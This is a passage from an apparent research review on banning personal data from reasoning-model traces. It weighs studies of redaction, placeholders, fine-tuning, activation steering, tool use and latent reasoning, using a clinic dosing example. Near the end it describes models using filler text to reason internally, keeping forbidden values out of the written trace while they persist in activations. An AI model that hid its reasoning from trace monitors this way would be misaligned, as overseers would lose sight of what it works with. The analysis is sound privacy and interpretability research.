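Suppose the clinic's model writes, "Her latest weight is 68 kg. 15 × 68 = 1,020. The dose is 1,020 mg." If a researcher deletes the weight from this trace, the model can still copy the correct dose into its answer. It no longer needs the weight once it has written the dose, but it may well have needed to write the weight down to calculate the dose. Tests on finished traces can therefore underestimate the effect of a ban.

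Removal experiments can also overestimate how much a ban would hurt performance, because a model under a ban can adapt. It might look up the weight in the prompt and multiply without writing 68, or it might find another method. When Chen and colleagues removed traces entirely, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved none of the AIME problems if it had to answer immediately but 46.3% if it could write freely, because it started reasoning again. They describe their study as a test of how models extract an answer from existing reasoning, and leave open whether models could write equally sparse reasoning themselves.

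Added text also affects finished and unfinished traces differently. Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into finished traces three times as often as the correct answer appeared, and accuracy stayed at 91.3%. When Yang and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into unfinished traces, the models often continued that line of thought and became much less accurate, though they could usually identify the text as irrelevant when asked. Short irrelevant passages distracted larger models more than smaller models. Any text that a model adds because of a ban, such as remarks about the rule, could therefore affect the reasoning that follows.

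| Method | Did the removed text help produce the rest of the trace? | Can the model adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting from a finished trace | Yes | No |
| Resampling from one sentence onward | No | Yes, but it may write the same content later |
| Blocking words during generation | No | Yes, by using other words |
| Training on edited traces | In the training examples, but not in the model's own traces | Yes, by learning a new way to reason |

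Resampling could imitate a content ban quite closely if researchers applied it to the whole trace. Each time the model wrote a sentence with forbidden content, a program would discard it and have the model try again. The model would not need to know about the rule, so the effort of obeying it could not reduce accuracy. The method might still reduce accuracy by forcing the model to use sentences it would rarely write. It could also be slow, since the models in Bogdan and colleagues' experiment tended to replace set-up sentences with equivalent ones.

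Current evidence suggests that wording is the easiest part to replace. Models reason about as well with terser solutions, and large ones can check their work without words such as "wait". Intermediate results are much harder to replace, unless the calculation is short or the answer can record them. Plans may matter as much, but a ban on personal data would rarely affect them. Restated values seem easier to replace than intermediate results, because small models learned to add without rewriting the digits, and GPT-OSS-120B did not need the words of a trace when it had the question. But neither experiment required an existing reasoning model to solve a new problem without writing down the values it was given.

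## What happens when personal data are kept out of the reasoning?

Several research groups have tried to keep personal data out of the traces of existing reasoning models and measured how well the models then performed. They instructed models to use placeholders, edited finished traces, trained models to follow rules while reasoning, or shifted the models' internal activations. These trials are closer to the clinic's ban than the tests on mathematics problems are. But in most of them the model only had to pass personal data on or leave them out, whereas calculating Helen Marsh's dose requires using her weight.

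### Deciding which details to share

In their main test, Green and colleagues give an assistant access to a user's profile. GPT-4o-mini generated 20 fictional profiles with 26 fields each, such as name, age, phone number, allergies, religious beliefs and favourite food. Each prompt contains a profile, a task such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, and a request for one of the fields. The model should share the field if the task requires it and refuse otherwise. For example, a doctor may need the user's age, but a restaurant usually doesn't. Combining 20 profiles, 26 fields and 8 tasks gives 4,160 prompts.

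Utility is the percentage of appropriate fields that the model shares, and privacy is the percentage of prompts in which it discloses nothing inappropriate. A model that always refuses would score 100% on privacy and 0% on utility.

The model doesn't need to know a field's value to decide whether to share that value. Whether a restaurant should learn the user's age does not depend on whether she is 34 or 41. The model needs the value only when it writes the answer, much as the clinic's model needs Marsh's name for the appointment letter. The test can therefore show whether models copy their answers from the trace, but we can learn little from it about reasoning that uses a value to work something out.

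The prompt told models to replace sensitive data with placeholders while reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used at least one placeholder in only 0.24% to 1.12% of their traces, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5.37%. Private data appeared in 19% to 78% of the traces, depending on the model.

Compliance looks very different depending on which of these figures is used. For most of the models, a little under half of the traces contained no private data, and these traces obeyed the ban whether or not they contained a placeholder. But every run included the instruction, so the results do not show how many of these traces would have contained no private data without it.

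Green and colleagues also read 100 traces with leaks and labelled the cause of each leak. Recall of a single value, as in "The user's age is 34", accounted for 74.8% of the labels. Another 16.5% were recall of several values, and 6.8% were references to the user by name. The researchers compare the recall to thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. In their example, the model states the age as soon as it has noted that someone wants it, before considering whether to share it. Recall at that point cannot be necessary for the decision, but it leaves a copy of the value that the model could use in its answer.

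In another experiment, the researchers made three models reason for longer by replacing the end marker with a phrase such as "But, wait," whenever a model tried to stop too early. When the traces grew from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share containing private data rose by 12.35 percentage points on average, but utility fell by 7.8 points in one model and 3.5 in another, and changed little in the third. More private data in the trace apparently did not make the models more useful, though the extra reasoning may have hidden a benefit because it also made them more reluctant to share anything.

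Later studies also found that models often write down protected information. Ahrend and colleagues gave six models a policy against restating personal data. The models leaked data in 52.3% of tests when they answered directly and in 86.3% when told to reason step by step. But the prompts also included requests for the protected data, such as to list any relevant e-mail addresses, so the models had conflicting instructions. The study did not measure how well the models could do some other task without restating the data.

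*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines sensitive conclusions that models piece together from fragments of private information. GLM-5.1, one of the newer models tested, wrote such conclusions in 89.8% of its traces and 82.7% of its final answers. The tests did not ban these conclusions, so the results don't measure how a ban would affect capability. They do show that a rule against only restating personal data can miss sensitive conclusions, because those conclusions may never have appeared in the input.

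### Editing the trace before the answer

Because instructions had so little effect, Green and colleagues removed the data with a procedure called Reason–Anonymise–Answer. After the model finishes reasoning, a detector replaces the private items in the trace with placeholders, and the model answers from the edited trace. The researchers built the detector on GPT-4o-mini, limited answers to 500 tokens and left the user's profile in the prompt.

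The table shows utility and the privacy of the answers as percentages. The first four models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Utility | Change in points | Privacy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 85 → 72 | −13 | 72 → 78 | +6 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 85 → 70 | −15 | 89 → 92 | +3 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 82 → 67 | −15 | 88 → 92 | +4 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 76 → 64 | −12 | 92 → 94 | +2 |
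| QwQ-32B | 80 → 78 | −2 | 87 → 87 | 0 |
| s1-32B | 77 → 67 | −10 | 86 → 86 | 0 |
| s1.1-32B | 86 → 83 | −3 | 68 → 78 | +10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 → 66 | +5 | 95 → 95 | 0 |

On average, utility fell by 8.13 points and privacy rose by 3.13. This is the clearest published sign that removing personal data from a reasoning trace can make a model less useful, but the loss has at least two possible causes.

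The model may have had trouble finding the value once the copy in the trace was gone, or it may have found the value easily but withheld it. Green and colleagues favour the second explanation for most models, because a trace full of placeholders suggests that the situation calls for discretion. The rise in privacy fits this explanation, since a more cautious model withholds details it should share as well as those it shouldn't.

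A third possibility is that the model copied the placeholder into its answer. The program that extracted personal data from the answers ignored placeholders, so an answer that gave the user's age as "[AGE]" would have counted as not sharing the age. The published scores do not separate such answers from refusals. The difference matters because software could fill in a placeholder afterwards but could not turn a refusal into an answer.

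Three of these models (R1-Llama-70B, R1-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B) were also tested without any reasoning, on a smaller set of prompts. Skipping the trace lowered their utility by 10.75 points on average, and anonymising it lowered their utility by 10.7 points. Anonymising the trace therefore did about as much harm as removing it. If the missing values were the only problem, the rest of the reasoning, including any conclusion that the request was appropriate, should still have helped. The placeholders may have worked against that conclusion.

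### Copying from the trace or from the prompt

To find out whether models take the values in their answers from the prompt or from the reasoning trace, Green and colleagues put the word "Female" in a user's profile and let the model finish reasoning. Then they changed every "Female" in the trace to "Woman" and had the model write its answer. If the model wrote "Woman", it must have drawn on the trace, and if it wrote "Female", on the prompt. They also ran the test with the two words exchanged, in case a model preferred one of them, and did the same with male users and with two phone number formats.

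Most models used the version in the prompt more often than the one in the trace, but they differed widely. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B relied least on the trace, and they lost little or nothing when the researchers anonymised it, as the copying explanation predicts.

But copying can hardly explain the whole loss in the other models. If a model usually takes values from the prompt, removing them from the trace should not lower utility by 10 to 15 points. After a swap, the trace still reads like ordinary reasoning, whereas a placeholder makes it obvious that something is missing. This difference is another reason to suspect that the placeholders made the models more cautious.

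If DeepSeek-R1 ignored the placeholders, its 5-point gain must have come from something else, such as chance or the interruption before the answer. Similar effects could have moved the other models' scores by a few points.

All these edits came after the model had finished reasoning. Like other deletions from finished traces, they test how the model uses the trace to produce its answer and cannot detect damage to the reasoning itself. The results therefore only weakly support Green and colleagues' view that sensitive data serve as scaffolding for the reasoning.

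### Passwords and names

Puerto and colleagues applied the same procedure to six smaller models from the Qwen 3 and Phi 4 families. They had a list of the private items in each prompt, so they could find every exact copy in the trace without a detector. An ordinary developer would not have this list and would need a detector. The filter that caught the most leaks in Ahrend and colleagues' comparison had an average recall of 85%, and it did poorly on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

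In PasswordEval, one of the two tests, the system prompt contains confidential information and the password a user must give to receive it. In one example, the information is an announcement, "Restoration of the Ancient Library". The trace must not contain the information or the password. The answer must never contain the password, but it must contain the information if the user has given the correct password. Utility is the percentage of cases with a correct password in which the model reveals the information.

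The other test, PEEP, consists of 2,062 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, in which annotators had marked names, places and other private details. In one conversation, the user asks for a reply to someone named Young, accepting a meeting on Thursday at 3 pm. The rule forbids the name in both the trace and the answer. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5.

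| Model | PasswordEval utility: original trace → redacted trace | PEEP rating: original trace → redacted trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 56.00% → 50.80% | 3.28 → 3.37 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 78.35% → 67.85% | 3.98 → 3.96 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.05% → 70.55% | 4.29 → 4.25 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 73.25% → 65.45% | 4.28 → 4.25 |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 64.35% → 56.70% | 2.96 → 3.00 |
| Phi 4 14B | 48.70% → 48.70% | 4.30 → 4.31 |

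Redaction lowered utility on PasswordEval by 5 to 11 points in five of the six models, but barely changed the PEEP ratings. The exception on PasswordEval was Phi 4 14B, whose traces rarely contained the secrets even before redaction. Its traces scored about 75 out of 100 for privacy, compared with 12 to 26 for the other models, so there was less to redact.

The 9.5-point drop in utility on PasswordEval may understate the loss from redaction. Qwen 3 8B originally gave no answer in about 52 of every 1,000 responses, and these counted as failures. The redaction procedure makes the model go on to an answer, so only about one response in 1,000 then failed for this reason.

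This contrast fits the idea that a ban does harm only when the model needs the data. In the clinic, the announcement would be like the name and date in Marsh's appointment letter, which the model has to reproduce exactly. The name "Young" would be like a detail that the letter should leave out. The loss on PasswordEval probably comes from the last step, in which the model has to retrieve the announcement from the prompt or overcome the impression that it should stay secret, because the model has already checked the password by the time of the redaction.

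PasswordEval is more sensitive to small flaws than the general rating of helpfulness and clarity. A response with a wrong or missing announcement loses the full point on PasswordEval, while a small flaw may barely lower the general rating. In a check of 50 responses, GPT-5 nano's ratings differed from a researcher's by 0.56 points on average. Random errors of this size largely cancel out over thousands of responses, but errors don't cancel out if the judge consistently overlooks the same kind of flaw.

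### Training models to reason without the secrets

Redaction doesn't show what happens when a model must reason without writing a secret at all. Puerto and colleagues come closer to an answer with models they trained on rules unrelated to privacy. These models use separate sets of added weights for the trace and the answer.

For comparison, the table also shows the models with only the answer weights. Their traces leaked about as much as before, so these models help separate the effects of training from the effects of leaving out the secrets.

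| Model | Trace privacy: untrained → trained | PasswordEval utility, untrained | With answer weights only | With both sets of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26.10 → 22.25 | 56.00% | 56.45% | 57.00% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 14.08 → 45.33 | 78.35% | 77.55% | 61.55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 13.28 → 78.96 | 80.05% | 79.25% | 80.55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.79 → 90.03 | 73.25% | 79.10% | 83.05% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 11.67 → 54.40 | 64.35% | 60.40% | 59.80% |
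| Phi 4 14B | 74.61 → 92.34 | 48.70% | 48.65% | 49.85% |

Qwen 3 14B kept most of the secrets out of its traces after training, yet its utility rose from 73.25% to 83.05%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the ban helped it. Before training, about 122 of every 1,000 responses lacked either a trace or an answer and scored zero. After training, none did. If incomplete responses were equally common among the prompts that counted towards utility, the untrained model's score on its complete responses was

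73.25% ÷ (1 − 0.122) = 83.4%

This is almost exactly the trained model's score. Training seems to have fixed the incomplete responses, and keeping the secrets out of the reasoning seems to have neither helped nor hurt the score. The answer weights support this, because they raised utility to 79.10% while the traces leaked as much as before. Puerto and colleagues attribute most of the incomplete responses to quantization, storing a model's weights with less precision to save memory. Out of 1,000 responses, another Phi 4 model they tested left 119 incomplete with quantization and 35 without it.

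The results from the two larger Qwen models are the best evidence so far that a model can use a secret without writing it in its trace. These models kept most of the secrets out of their traces and performed about as well as they did with the answer weights alone, or slightly better.

But PasswordEval is a favourable case. Attention can compare two short strings and copy a phrase in a single pass, so the model never needs several steps to use the secret. A model that passes this test might still get a dose wrong if it had to compare a patient's recorded weights, pick the latest and calculate with it, without writing any of them down.

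The smaller models did less well. Qwen 3 4B lost 16.8 points although its traces still contained many of the secrets. It lost only 0.8 points with the answer weights alone, so the damage came from the trace weights. These may have harmed the model by preventing it from writing the secrets or by making its reasoning worse in general. The second explanation is plausible, since the models also lost many points in mathematics after the same training, even though they had no secrets to leave out there. In the smallest model, privacy on PasswordEval became worse, so its stable utility doesn't show what effect a ban would have.

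On PEEP, training improved privacy in all six models. The combined score for traces and answers rose from 56.38 to 87.85 in Qwen 3 14B and from 52.49 to 65.68 in Qwen 3 8B. The 14B model's rating fell only slightly, from 4.28 to 4.20, while the 8B model's fell from 4.29 to 3.97. But after training, the 8B model wrote no trace in more than half of the conversations, so its rating is poor evidence about reasoning without names.

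Phi 4 14B's rating fell the most, from 4.30 to 3.69. Redacting its traces had not changed its rating, and the answers were not supposed to contain the names. The training itself probably caused the drop, although the redaction result cannot rule out that the names had helped earlier in the reasoning.

### A report of almost no loss

Das and colleagues came to a more optimistic conclusion than the other two groups. They tested five models unmodified, with a long prompt that forbade personal data in the reasoning, and after fine-tuning on their set of 350 questions with sanitized reasoning. Utility scores changed by between −3.27 and +0.44 points out of 100. The table also shows the share of tokens in the traces that were personal data from the prompt.

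| Model | Utility before | Change with prompt | Change with fine-tuning | Personal data in the trace: before / prompt / fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.55 | −2.30 | −0.80 | 5.0% / 5.8% / 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 98.95 | −0.05 | −3.27 | 6.8% / 7.6% / 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.09 | −2.43 | −0.31 | 3.0% / 1.3% / 0.8% |
| Phi-4 | 97.23 | −1.99 | −0.79 | 12.1% / 2.5% / 1.3% |
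| QwQ-32B | 97.23 | +0.44 | +0.44 | 8.2% / 4.1% / not usable |

(For QwQ-32B after fine-tuning, the paper reports a reduction of 10.8 percentage points from a starting value of 8.2%, which is impossible.)

Some of these results are uninformative because the ban did not work. In two models, the prompt slightly increased the share of personal data in the trace. The prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's utility by only 0.05 points, but by this measure the model had not stopped writing personal data. Das and colleagues state in a later abstract that models that follow instructions well "can suppress leakage through prompting alone". For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence for that claim is a privacy score from a language model, since the share of personal data in the trace went up.

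Fine-tuning worked much better. Afterwards, GPT-OSS-20B wrote almost no personal data, and its utility score fell by less than a point. If the utility scores were reliable, this would be strong evidence for the habit hypothesis.

However, the scores come from GPT-4o-mini, which was instructed to judge whether the answer was correct and whether the trace supported it, without an answer key. All five models scored between 97 and 99 before any intervention, and the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, scored highest. Either the questions were very easy or the judge was lenient. Easy questions can hide a loss, as in the tests of output formats, and a lenient judge may give a worse answer the same score. The instructions could also have exaggerated the loss, because a correct answer might lose points if the trace no longer contained the data that supported it.

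Refusals are another problem. The prompt allows them, and some of the training examples teach them. In one, the user asks for a patient's home address and insurance number, and the model learns to decline, which is reasonable if the user has no right to the data. But a model trained this way might also decline to calculate Marsh's dose, and the judge had no instructions for scoring refusals. If it scored them as correct, utility could stay high while the model stopped doing the task.

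The average also hides the result that matters most. The test prompts belong to six categories, including one with incidental data and one with task-critical data, such as a medical history for a diagnosis. Das and colleagues report the leakage for each category but only the average utility. Since the average gives all six categories the same weight, a loss confined to one category would appear only a sixth as large:

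average loss = loss in one category ÷ 6

The average loss of 3.27 points in DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B could therefore reflect a loss of nearly 20 points on questions that need the data and none on the rest, or a small loss in every category. In a clinic, the model would still write good letters but be unreliable on doses in the first case, and would do slightly worse at everything in the second.

Of everything tested in these trials, the category with necessary data comes closest to the dose calculation. To make it a proper test, researchers would need to use questions with a single correct answer, such as a number of milligrams, count refusals as errors, and report accuracy separately for necessary and incidental data. Without these changes, the results mainly support the narrower claim that models can leave out personal data on easy questions without a large drop in the apparent quality of their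 answers.

### Shifting the model's activations

Batra and colleagues evaluated SALT, their steering method, on the profile test from Green's group. They used 15% of the prompts to find the direction associated with leaking, another 15% to choose the strength of the shift, and the remaining 2,912 for the test. GPT-4o-mini judged the leaks and the quality of the answers.

| Model | Traces that leaked | Utility |
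|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% → 59.5% | 0.812 → 0.843 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% → 31.6% | 0.758 → 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7% → 5.3% | 0.106 → 0.109 |

The paper reports these changes as reductions in leakage of 18.2%, 17.9% and 31.2%, relative to each model's starting rate. The 31.2% reduction, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, was a drop of only 2.4 percentage points in the share of traces that leaked. That model scored only about 0.1 for utility with or without the shift, so it had little utility to lose and its result cannot show that the shift is harmless.

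QwQ-32B became slightly more useful, but most of its traces still leaked personal data. Only about 13 in 100 traces changed from leaking to not leaking, so even if leaving out the data did serious harm, the effect on average usefulness would be limited. QwQ-32B was also one of the two models that relied least on their traces in the swap experiment, so one would expect it to lose little.

The Llama model's utility fell by 0.048, while the share of traces that leaked personal data fell by 0.069. If only the answers whose traces stopped leaking had got worse, each would have lost about 0.70 on average (0.048 ÷ 0.069), which is nearly as much as the model's average score. It seems more likely that shifting the activations also harmed other answers, or that part of the loss was due to chance. Shifting the activations by the same amount in a random direction would show how much damage any disturbance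 of that size causes.

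## When can a placeholder do the work of the forbidden text?

A placeholder can stand for Helen Marsh's name while the model plans the clinic's appointment letter. The trace might contain "write to [NAME], confirm Tuesday at 10:30, ask her to bring her medication." When the model writes the letter, it can look up the name in the prompt, or ordinary software can replace [NAME] afterwards.

For the dose, the model can write

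dose = 15 mg/kg × [WEIGHT]

but it cannot work out the product in writing, because a label has no numerical value. It can compute 15 × 68 = 1,020 mg internally and write only the result, or it can call a tool that knows the weight. Otherwise it fails, by giving a wrong number, refusing, or answering "15 × [WEIGHT] mg". If the ban also covers anything from which a reader could infer the weight, the result may appear only in the final answer.

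More steps in the calculation do not always mean more steps without writing. Suppose again that the clinic reduces Marsh's dose by a quarter and splits it into three parts. In the usual order, all three results would reveal her weight. But the model could first combine the numbers that don't depend on her weight:

15 × 0.75 ÷ 3 = 3.75 mg/kg

The model then has to do only one step internally, 3.75 × 68 = 255 mg. A ban should therefore do less harm when the model can leave the forbidden value until last. It can't do that if it needs the value early on to decide which of several rules applies.

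### Referring, comparing and computing

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that disguises private values before a prompt leaves the user's computer. It separates values whose format is all that matters to the model, such as names and card numbers, from values whose size matters, such as ages and salaries. For a content ban, it helps to divide the second group further, because comparing a value with something requires less information than computing with it.

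| Use | Example from the clinic | Substitute that keeps the function | What the substitute reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring | Addressing a letter to Marsh | A unique label, such as [PATIENT_1] | What kind of detail it is and where it recurs |
| Comparing | Checking whether a rule for patients over 65 applies | A category, such as "over 65" | A range that contains the value |
| Computing | Multiplying her weight by 15 | A tool that fills in the value | The formula, and the value too if the result returns to the trace |
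| Computing | Reusing her dose in a later step | A derived value, such as 1,020 mg | The weight, to anyone who knows the rate |

A label only shows which mentions refer to the same person. If a letter mentions Marsh, her daughter and her doctor, the model needs three different labels to keep them apart. Labels such as [DAUGHTER] make this easier but reveal a relationship. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) warns that details that indirectly identify someone may remain after software replaces names with placeholders, and that a single missed name defeats the safeguard.

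To use a category, the model has to compare Marsh's date of birth with today's date internally once, and it can then write "over 65" and reason from there. One category reveals little, but several together can reveal the exact value. If a patient weighs between 40 and 103 kg, there are 64 possible weights in whole kilograms, and six well-chosen yes-or-no comparisons identify the right one, since 2⁶ = 64.

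A category is rarely enough to calculate with. If we know only that Marsh weighs over 60 kg, we can conclude only that her dose is over 900 mg. A category can be enough when the calculation ends in a comparison. If the clinic capped the dose at 1,000 mg, the model could write "the cap applies" and give the right answer, and a reader would learn only that Marsh weighs at least 67 kg.

How much a derived value reveals depends on what else the reader knows. Marsh's body-mass index, which is weight divided by height squared, does not reveal her weight to someone who doesn't know her height.

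### Replacing a value in the prompt

Most research on substitutes replaces private details in the prompt, so the model never sees them. A model can't calculate Marsh's dose if [WEIGHT] replaces the number in the prompt. A ban that applies only to the trace, like the one Puerto and colleagues tested, leaves the weight in the prompt. Studies of altered prompts can show which substitutes preserve a function of the text they replace, but they may greatly overstate the loss from a ban on the trace. They could also understate it, because the model in those studies doesn't have to follow a rule while it reasons. None of the studies below tested replacement in the prompt and replacement in the trace on the same tasks.

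Placeholders work well for referring to forbidden text if they look like the original. Roy Chowdhury's group encrypted the private details in 31 customer orders and asked GPT-4 for facts from them. When the encrypted values kept their format, so that a five-digit postcode became another five-digit number, every answer was correct after software restored the originals. Accuracy fell to 71% with random strings and to 77% with values in the wrong format.

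For values whose size matters, the system adds random noise. It replaces a value x with another value i with a probability proportional to

e^(−ε · |x − i| / 2)

where ε controls the strength of the protection. With ε = 1, the system is about 37% as likely to replace 68 kg with 70 kg as to leave it at 68. Comparisons usually survive such small changes. When the model had to identify the higher of two credit card balances, all its answers were correct.

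Noisy numbers work less well as placeholders when the model has to calculate with them, because the error carries over into the result. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues added noise to the numbers in financial reports and had GPT-4o answer questions that required calculation. Without noise, the median error was zero. It was 2.4% with ε = 2, the weakest protection in this test, and 7.8% with ε = 0.5. For Marsh's dose, errors of this size would be about 25 mg and 79 mg. Software that had the formula could correct the answer afterwards, but it could also calculate the dose itself.

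Some tasks barely depend on the private details. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) had small language models predict from case documents whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The documents contained 86 private details on average. Replacing them with category labels, random strings or a row of Xs lowered the score by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence about chat models, because the models were classifiers trained for this task.

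Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested five chat models on eleven sets of tasks. They replaced each private detail with a consistent label, so that London became "<LOC>-1" throughout a text, and restored the originals in the answers before scoring them. Scores typically fell by less than 5 points on tests of school science and common sense. They fell by 22 to 47 points on questions about retrieved documents, which the researchers attribute to the models needing the actual names. Models did as well or better on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, perhaps because the names had triggered false associations. Unique labels worked significantly better than a single marker for everything, and telling the model that the text was anonymised made no discernible difference. The researchers left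 out mathematics, so the results are little evidence about calculation.

The real name of a person or city also lets a model use what it learned about them in training. Banning the name from the trace doesn't remove it from the prompt, so the model should still be able to use this knowledge. For a patient such as Marsh, who is not a public figure, the model has no such knowledge to lose.

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) found a clear loss from replacing all private details with the same marker. For 237 real chatbot requests, a language model judged whether each new answer was at least as good as the original. GPT-4o-mini passed 88.2% of the time with the full request and 77.2% when [REDACTED] replaced every private detail. The researchers then had a small model on the user's own computer write a request without the private details, send it to GPT-4o-mini, and combine the reply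 with the original request. This raised the score to 85.5%, although 7.5% of the private details still reached GPT-4o-mini. The small model scored 81.5% on its own, so consulting the larger one added only 4 points.

### Do stronger models depend less on private details?

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the most private version of each prompt that still produced an acceptable answer. The search could replace each detail with a label such as [NAME1] or a category such as "a city in the U.S.", or leave it unchanged. The table shows the results for everyday requests.

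| Model | Label was enough | Category was enough | Original kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Categories revealed more than labels, as expected. Working from the altered text, other language models correctly guessed 6% to 15% of the details replaced by categories and 3% to 8% of those replaced by labels, depending on the set of prompts.

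Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do without more of the private details, whereas Deußer and colleagues found that the most capable models lost the most accuracy. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhou's group could keep any detail the model needed, and its fixed-answer questions were ones that all nine models had already answered correctly five times. Deußer's group replaced every detail its software found, and weak models had less accuracy to lose. One scored zero on two tests with or without the details. A very small model may also give a worse answer after any change to its prompt, and Zhou's search would then count the changed detail as necessary.

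### Letting a tool fill in the value

A tool can do the computation if it reads the weight directly from the patient's record. The model writes "15 × [WEIGHT]", and software looks up the weight (68) and puts the product in the answer, so the weight never enters the trace. But if the product returned to the trace for use in a later step, it would reveal the weight, so intermediate results need placeholders too.

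In *Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning*, Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models to reason with such placeholders. In one example, the model writes "[20 + 35 = y1]" and then "[90 − y1 = y2]". Once the reasoning is complete, an equation solver fills in 55 and 35. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, now an old model.

| Training | GSM8K | SVAMP (simpler word problems) |
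|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written solutions | 35.4% | 46.9% |
| Placeholders, with a second model solving the equations | 35.0% | 51.5% |
| Placeholders, with an equation solver | 38.3% | 54.2% |

Planning a calculation before knowing its intermediate results did not make the model less accurate. When people checked 200 GSM8K answers, they found arithmetic errors in 25.2% of the ordinary solutions and in none of the solutions that used the solver.

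But Gao and colleagues replaced only the results of calculations. Their model would write Marsh's weight in full, as in "[15 × 68 = y1]". *AbstRaL* (2025), a later method, comes closer to what the clinic needs. It also replaces the numbers in the question with symbols, and trains models to derive a general solution from them.

Writing a formula may be easier for models than calculating its result. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to answer without written reasoning, they failed mainly at the arithmetic, not at finding the right expression. A tool that does the arithmetic would therefore take over the step they have the most trouble with.

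The model still has to choose the right value. Since Marsh weighed 71 kg in May and 68 kg in June, [WEIGHT] is ambiguous, and the model would have to write something like [WEIGHT_JUNE]. If it chose the wrong label, the tool would do the arithmetic correctly but return the wrong dose.

### Working without writing the value down

Without a tool, the model has to use the placeholder's value internally. Researchers test this ability by making models answer without writing any reasoning first. That test is stricter than a content ban, which still lets the model write its plan, the formula and any permitted numbers.

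Many of these tests require a model to combine facts from memory. Greenblatt's follow-up to the filler-token tests, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall the age and then the element, without writing either step. The filler was a count from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two facts: no filler → filler | Three facts: no filler → filler |
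|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, correctly answered 9.7% of the questions with two facts and 3.9% of those with three. No model did much better than chance on questions with four facts. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 date from 2025, so the best current models can probably do more.

Other studies also found this ability to be recent and unreliable. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned two invented facts could not combine them without writing out their reasoning, but they sometimes succeeded when one of the facts was real. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch began to combine two facts without writing only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. In *Omanic* (2026), models that could answer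 every step separately were still right only about 60% of the time when they directly answered questions that required combining facts.

The clinic's model has an easier task because Marsh's weight is in the prompt, so it doesn't have to recall it. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables that contained all the facts it needed. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model made two or three lookups in a row without error and correctly answered more than 75% of the questions that required four. The lookups required only matching text, not arithmetic.

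Calculating with values from the prompt is harder. In one problem from *Reading Between the Dots*, ab is 51, da is 2ab − 21, and the model has to find 3da − 79. If it could write out its steps, it would note that da is 81 and then answer 164. Without written steps, DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of such problems, and adding filler between the question and answer raised that to 61%. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36%.

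A model can also produce the filler itself. When the researchers told Kimi K2.5, a newer reasoning model, not to reason in words, it wrote filler in 71% of its attempts. Its accuracy was 46% when it used counting as filler, up from 29% without filler. A model under a content ban might use permitted text in the same way, to gain processing steps while it works with the forbidden value internally. The value would then be missing from the log but still present in the model's activations. In their experiments, the researchers recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values from activations.

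### Why a more capable model may lose less

If a ban forces a model to perform k steps internally, and the model gets each of them right with probability p, then

capability cost = A · (1 − pᵏ)

where A is its accuracy with free reasoning. This assumes that errors in different steps are independent and that the ban has no other effect. The table shows the cost for two invented models that both get 95% of doses right when they can write freely.

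| Steps without writing | Cost if p = 99% | Cost if p = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 19 points |
| 3 | 3 points | 46 points |

The models look equally good until the ban takes effect. A more capable model may lose less because it is more reliable at each internal step. It may also need fewer internal steps if it first combines the permitted numbers into 3.75 mg/kg.

This advantage depends on the task. A capable model can still lose a lot on problems that require many dependent steps with the forbidden value, and users may well choose a capable model for those problems. General capability is also an imperfect guide to p. In Greenblatt's tests of recall from memory, Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

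A model trained under a ban may learn to express the same information in other words, so unchanged accuracy does not show that the forbidden content was unnecessary.

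## What do people lose when they may not store information outside their heads?

A nurse working out Helen Marsh's dose on paper might write down her weight, "68 kg", even with the record open on the desk. Psychologists have compared how well people do with and without notes and similar aids. Their experiments suggest when copying information helps and when it is mostly habit, though they can't show what happens inside a language model.

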